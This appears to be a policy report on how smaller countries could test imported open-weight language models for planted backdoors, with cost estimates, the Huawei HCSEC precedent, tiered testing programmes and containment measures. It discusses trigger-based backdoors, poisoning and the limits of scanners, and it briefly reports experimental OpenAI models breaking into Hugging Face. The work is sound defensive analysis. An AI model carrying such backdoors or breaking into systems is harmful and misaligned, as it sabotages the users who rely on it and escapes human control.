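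Writing software is more demanding, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is the most serious candidate for it. Nvidia (2026) released it on 4 June with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token. The technical report claims that it is about as accurate as the best publicly available models. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* notes that the most capable open-weight models for building agents had recently come from China, and presents Nemotron as an American alternative. Moonshot and Alibaba have released models since then, so a ministry would have to compare the models on its own tasks.

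It is not clear that Nemotron counts as fully open. The technical report says Nvidia has released the training data, but Nvidia's developer site says only that it releases "much of the training data pipeline". If any data are missing, poisoned documents could be among them.

For most countries, a fully open model is still foreign, and its developer could also have planted a backdoor, but anyone can investigate it. Ai2 lists several problems that outsiders have found this way, including unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, though none of its examples is a planted trigger.

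## What could a country without a frontier laboratory do in practice?

A country without a frontier laboratory can afford most of the checks that exist. One rented server can run the largest open-weight models, and a team of five could catch altered files and some crude backdoors. A bigger budget buys better tests, but nobody has shown that any test catches a backdoor planted by a capable foreign intelligence service. The country therefore also has to limit the harm an imported model could do.

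### What the largest models require

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

These models are also very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them to process each token (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Mistral Large 4, from France, has one trillion weights and uses 49 billion at a time (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). In July, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion of them (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026).

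A trillion weights take up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Developers often compress them to half a byte.

| Model | Country | Weights | At one byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | China | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 550 billion | 0.55 TB | 0.28 TB |

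Running a model takes more memory than this, because the server also has to store intermediate results for each conversation. Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips, puts the requirement for the earlier Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together hold about 2.3 terabytes. A ministry using older 80-gigabyte chips would need at least 20, spread over three servers. If a B300 costs $5 an hour to rent, renting the eight-chip server would cost about $350,000 a year.

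### The cost of scanning and retraining

The simplest way to search for a trigger is to insert each token in the model's vocabulary into a set of test prompts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so a test with 150 prompts would need 24 million answers. Thunder Compute lists API prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the test would cost about $22,000 if each prompt and each answer were 50 tokens long. Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a thousand tokens of reasoning per answer would raise the cost to about $380,000.

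A team with the weights could probably skip the model's reasoning by writing the start of its answer for it. The test might then take one server two or three weeks and cost about $17,000. It would cover only single-token triggers whose payloads the team knew how to recognise.

Published scanners would need adapting before they could be used on Kimi K3. Microsoft's scanner measures the attention from a prompt's tokens to a candidate trigger. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 uses a newer kind of attention that keeps a running summary of the text instead of scoring each pair of tokens, so the scanner could take its usual measurement only in the other 24. Each expert layer also has 896 parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. A backdoor could sit in experts that ordinary test prompts rarely reach.

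Nobody has published detection rates for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is 200 times as large as the largest model Microsoft tested, which had 14 billion weights, and 40 times as large as the largest in ToxScreen, which had 70 billion. The gap is smaller if one counts only the weights used for each token, but a backdoor can be in any of the model's weights.

Retraining needs far more memory than scanning, because the usual method stores about 16 bytes for every weight. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that comes to 45 terabytes, or about 20 servers. Training on 100 million tokens would take only about 43 chip-hours, because each token uses 104 billion of the model's weights. A country would therefore pay mainly for enough chips to hold the model. Renting the required 160 chips for a day costs about $19,000.

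| Task with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Equipment | Time and computing cost | Staff for the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store and fingerprint the file | One ordinary computer with a large disk | Half an hour | One person for a day |
| Run and scan it | One server with eight B300 chips | Hours to weeks, up to about $20,000 | Three engineers for two or three months |
| Retrain all of it | About 20 such servers | A day, about $20,000 per attempt | Five to ten engineers for several months |

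The staff figures are rough guesses, and a team would get faster with practice. Many ministries could avoid most of the expense by choosing a smaller model. One with 30 billion weights fits on a single chip and is close in size to the models researchers have tested scanners on.

### Britain's laboratory for Huawei equipment

The closest precedent for a national testing programme is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but Britain's security services vetted the staff and chose which products they examined. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes unusually good access. The building was approved to hold all of Huawei's source code and had room for copies of British operators' networks. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported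 several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems.

The board became less confident as the centre learned more. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated" in 2015–16. Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* could offer "only limited assurance", and the board repeated that verdict in 2019.

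One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the software in use came from the code it read. A build program turns the source code that engineers write into the binary file that runs on the equipment. HCSEC tried to rebuild four products from source and check that the results matched Huawei's binaries. By early 2019 it had managed this for one product, in a version that no British operator could deploy. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools gave different results each time. The board concluded that nobody could be confident the inspected code had produced the software running in British networks.

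The centre found no sabotage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted that judgement and called for unified security standards across the industry. But the NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the defects, whatever their cause.

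By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the centre could match to source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei had also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software. By then, American sanctions on Huawei had reduced the centre's productivity and forced it to move into a new company. In July 2020 the NCSC told operators to stop buying certain products because it expected the sanctions to make them too hard to check. The government decided that month to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Ten years of inspection had improved understanding of the equipment, but a third country's trade policy helped to end the arrangement.

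### Where model weights differ from software

An AI laboratory modelled on HCSEC would partly avoid the problem of matching source to binary. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can run the exact file its experts tested, and can confirm the match by checking the file's fingerprint.

In other respects the laboratory would be worse off than HCSEC, whose staff could read source code and point to the line that caused a fault. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data and training program, and most developers don't release all of this. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the size and collection method of its training data as undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

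Repair is also harder, because a state that retrains a model cannot confirm that it has removed an unknown trigger, whereas HCSEC could check a corrected program by reading it again.

Huawei also cooperated because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. It paid for the centre and supplied equipment on request, though auditors noted that six of the nine hardware deliveries requested in 2020 came late. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales contract with the ministries that download them. A country would have more influence if it bought an API service from the developer or negotiated together with other buyers.

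HCSEC's experience suggests that smaller countries could struggle to find qualified staff. Its employees needed both rare skills and the highest level of security clearance, and the board described the pool of suitable candidates as small. People who can search a trillion-weight model for backdoors are probably even rarer.

### What states do now

Governments have mostly chosen restrictions that do not depend on finding a trigger. In 2025 Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek's products from government use, mainly because of concerns about where users' data would go. Running the model locally would keep that data under the government's control but would not remove any hidden triggers.

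The American order of October 2026 excludes DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, point out that it is unclear how the order applies to fine-tuned versions of these models, or to models trained on their outputs. They mention Nvidia's Nemotron as an example, so the uncertainty could affect the most capable American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Any procurement rule that names a company will need to specify which derivative models it covers.

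Exporting states may restrict supply as well. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. An importer that had downloaded a model would keep its copy but might not receive the next version.

Some countries adapt foreign models to local needs. Singapore's SEA-LION v4, a model for South-East Asian languages, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Singapore's engineers can compare the finished model with the original Qwen, but this comparison would not reveal a backdoor already in Qwen.

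Other countries have built their own models. A public consortium in Switzerland trained its fully open model on public supercomputers. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 chips in its own European data centres. At $5 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $29 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A middle-sized country could afford this, although it would still have to find people with the right skills.

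Mistral also planned about three weeks of testing by developers, security specialists and government authorities before it released the weights. This gives governments a chance to object before a model spreads, and importers could ask other exporters for the same. But Mistral released the weights after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). An authority that had tested the preview would have had to repeat its tests on the final weights.

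Several governments have testing bodies. The United States, Britain and eight other governments share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan have evaluation bodies outside the network. Estonia's foreign intelligence service examined DeepSeek-R1 and found that it distorted facts about the Baltic states, so a small country can usefully test for open bias.

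UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after the model's launch. By contrast, a former US diplomat writing in Just Security says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. A country that relies on another government's tests has to accept that government's timetable and its choice of what to test.

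### Proposals to test, standardise or restrict

Just Security's proposal is the most detailed. The US government would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results, which could be done for about $60 million a year. Its standards institute, NIST, would set thresholds for jailbreaks, hijacked agents, backdoors and political alignment. These would be voluntary at first, but cloud companies and government buyers could later write them into contracts. The test results would also support legal restrictions on one company, as with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, or on a category of technology, as with Chinese connected cars in 2025.

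Under the proposal, a model that passed such standards "would be considered safe", whichever country it came from. This could work for jailbreaks, because a tester can measure how often they succeed, but it is a mistake for backdoors, because a clean scan does not rule one out. Certifying a model as safe despite this would help a capable attacker, because ministries would then relax their other precautions.

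A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, as Just Security acknowledges, and it would deprive a country of a tool that it might need in an emergency. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models because they are cheap, run on the user's own machines and are useful for defence. When experimental OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, safety rules stopped commercial American models from analysing the attack. Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

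Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government fund research on detection, publish security guidance, set up a centre for developers and agencies to share information about threats, and organise exercises in which security firms try to poison frontier models. Other countries could adopt most of this. Shared reports would be particularly useful to small importers, because once one country finds a trigger in a popular model, every other user can check for it within minutes.

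An importing state should not expect a cloud company to have done this work. Just Security notes that Microsoft's documentation describes models the company does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, as "not evaluated" and leaves customers to assess them.

### A programme in three tiers

A country can start with a small team and add to it. The costs below assume $150,000 a year per staff member and the computing prices used above.

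A **small team** of five people with one server would cost about $1.1 million a year. Its most useful test would be to ask the model for the same programs on behalf of each of the country's own agencies, which no foreign laboratory is likely to do. To detect whether any of 30 agency names raises the share of flawed programs from 10% to 15%, with a threshold strict enough for 30 comparisons, the team would need about 1,400 programs per name, or 43,000 in total with a neutral comparison group. At 10,000 tokens each, including reasoning, these would cost about $6,500 through Kimi K3's API. The team would need automated attacks to check the programs, because there would be too many to review by hand and ordinary code scanners miss too much.

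| Check | Model | Question it answers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the file's fingerprint with the developer's | Open-weight | Has anyone altered the file since release? | What the developer put in it |
| Request programs for each national agency | Both | Does the model write clearly worse code for any of them? | Triggers that nobody listed, and smaller effects |
| Run published scanners | Open-weight, mainly smaller models | Does it contain a simple backdoor made from a known recipe? | Backdoors designed to pass those scanners |
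| Send the same tasks from a ministry account and an unconnected one | API | Does the provider treat the ministry differently? | Special treatment of only a few requests |
| Repeat a fixed set of prompts every day | API | Has the model changed? | Why it changed |

A national institute of forty people, about as many as HCSEC had, could run five servers and retrain a large model a hundred times a year for roughly $10 million. It could use the retraining to plant practice backdoors in the imported model itself and measure how many its scanner finds. Nobody has published that measurement for a model this large. The institute could also develop a scanner in secret, so that exporters could not train against it.

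| Check | Model | Question it answers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for practice backdoors planted in the same model | Open-weight | What share of backdoors like these would the institute catch? | The share it would catch of a foreign service's |
| Retrain, then test the practice backdoors again | Open-weight | Does cleaning remove backdoors the institute knows about? | Whether it removed an unknown one |
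| Subtract one release from the next | Open-weight | What did the latest training change? | Anything already present in the older release |
| Examine escrowed weights or inspect the provider | API | Does the model show signs of a backdoor to an examiner who has the weights? | Backdoors that white-box tests miss |
| Require attestation for the live service | API | Does the service run the weights the institute examined? | Whether those weights are clean |

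Kimi K3.1 Pro would suit the third of these checks. Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further and replacing some of its attention layers, so the institute could subtract the old weights from the new ones in the layers Moonshot did not replace.

A pooled regional facility with 120 staff, 20 servers and enough computing to make 600 test models a year would cost about $37 million. If ten countries split the cost, each could pay less than half the price of a national institute. Half of the test models could be made without hidden triggers, and 300 such models is about the number needed to show that a scanner's false positive rate is below 1%. The result would apply mainly to variants of the models the facility had chosen to copy.

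| Check | Model | Question it answers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run secret tests on hundreds of clean and backdoored models | Open-weight | How often does each scanner miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm? | How well the test backdoors resemble real ones |
| Hire rival teams to plant backdoors and hide them | Open-weight | How far does detection fall against skilled attackers? | Whether a foreign service is more skilled |
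| Negotiate for training data and signed training records | Both | Did the declared data produce these weights? | Poisoned documents within the declared data |
| Send coordinated requests from many countries | API | Does the provider treat some countries differently? | Triggers that depend on anything else |
| Share incidents and suspicious outputs | Both | Has another member already found this trigger? | Triggers that nobody has set off |

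A regional facility would have political problems that a national one avoids. A member state might want its own company's models treated leniently, as France might with Mistral, or might leak the secret scanner to its intelligence service. Huawei held the deputy chair of HCSEC's oversight board, and Britain hired outside auditors every year to check that the centre remained independent. A regional facility could also hire outside auditors every year, and exclude members from decisions about their own exports.

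### Limiting the harm, whatever the model contains

Testing leaves some risk at every tier, so a ministry also has to decide what an imported model can see and do. Much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which gives it access to files and lets it run programs. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, cited in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall), argues that safety increasingly depends on this whole system, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment, or sandbox, it works in.

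The ministry should **fix the version** by storing the tested file, recording its fingerprint and refusing to load any other. It must do the same for the accompanying code. The loading instructions on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* include the setting "trust_remote_code", which allows the user's computer to run programs supplied with the model. This code could do harm even if the weights contain no trigger. It is short enough for an engineer to read, and the ministry can then keep the approved copy or write its own.

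**The ministry can host the model locally and cut its outside connections.** This stops a triggered model from sending data out, but not from writing flawed code. Coding agents often need to download software packages, so the ministry can keep approved copies on an internal server.

**A country could give the model as few permissions as possible.** An agent that repairs one program does not need access to the others, or to passwords for live systems. It can work on a temporary copy, and a person can decide whether to accept the changes. If a trigger fires, the payload can damage only what the agent could reach.

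**A country could hide information that the model does not need.** A simple filter could replace the tax authority's name with "Agency A" before a prompt reaches the model. This would disable the trigger in the ministry's coding model at almost no cost. The filter would not be reliable by itself, because web addresses, comments and licence notices in the code could still reveal the agency.

**A country could have someone else review the code.** Suppose a trigger raises the share of flawed programs from 10% to 15%, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Then 3% of all programs get through with flaws when the trigger is active, compared with 2% when it isn't. Review cuts the attacker's gain from five percentage points to one, and it also removes most accidental flaws. An attacker could choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss, so people should still check the most sensitive parts, such as login code,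 by hand.

**A state can use several suppliers.** If every ministry uses the same coding model, one backdoor can reach all of them. A second supplier gives the state a replacement if it has to withdraw a model suddenly, and a second model can review code the first one writes. But two models may be less independent than they look. Developers train on much of the same public text, which outsiders can poison, and sometimes on each other's outputs. The White House's science adviser has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly from the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5. Each extra model also needs its own tests.

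### How much evidence each use requires

The same model can be acceptable for one job and unacceptable for another. For each job, a ministry should ask how much damage a hidden trigger could plausibly cause at worst, and whether anyone would notice in time to reverse it.

| Use | A plausible payload | Evidence to require | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public documents | Slanted wording on certain topics | Fingerprint and tests for open bias | Spot checks by people who know both languages |
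| Summarising confidential letters | Sending the contents out, or leaving out key facts | The same, plus published scanners | Local hosting, no outside connection, originals kept at hand |
| Writing internal software | Occasional security flaws | All of the small team's checks | Sandboxed agents and independent code review |
| Writing login or payment systems | A rare flaw aimed at one agency | The national institute's checks, or a fully open model | Hidden agency names, attack tests and manual review |
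| Operating a power grid | A wrong command at a chosen moment | No available test is sufficient | Advice only, with people and conventional safety systems in control |

Some limits make a model less useful. Work slows down when a person must approve every command, and a coding model with no internet access will know less about recent software. For translation, the drawbacks of heavy precautions would outweigh the harm they prevent. On a power grid, a single triggered command could cause a blackout before any operator reacted, so even a very small chance of a backdoor is too high to give a model direct control. This applies equally to models from China, the United States and France.

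The table is harder to apply than it looks because software moves from one use to another. Just Security gives the example of code written by a start-up and later used by a defence contractor. A state should therefore record which model wrote each piece of software. If a tax authority wants to reuse the login routine from a town council's booking page, it can then check whether an imported model wrote the routine and, if so, give it the stricter review first.
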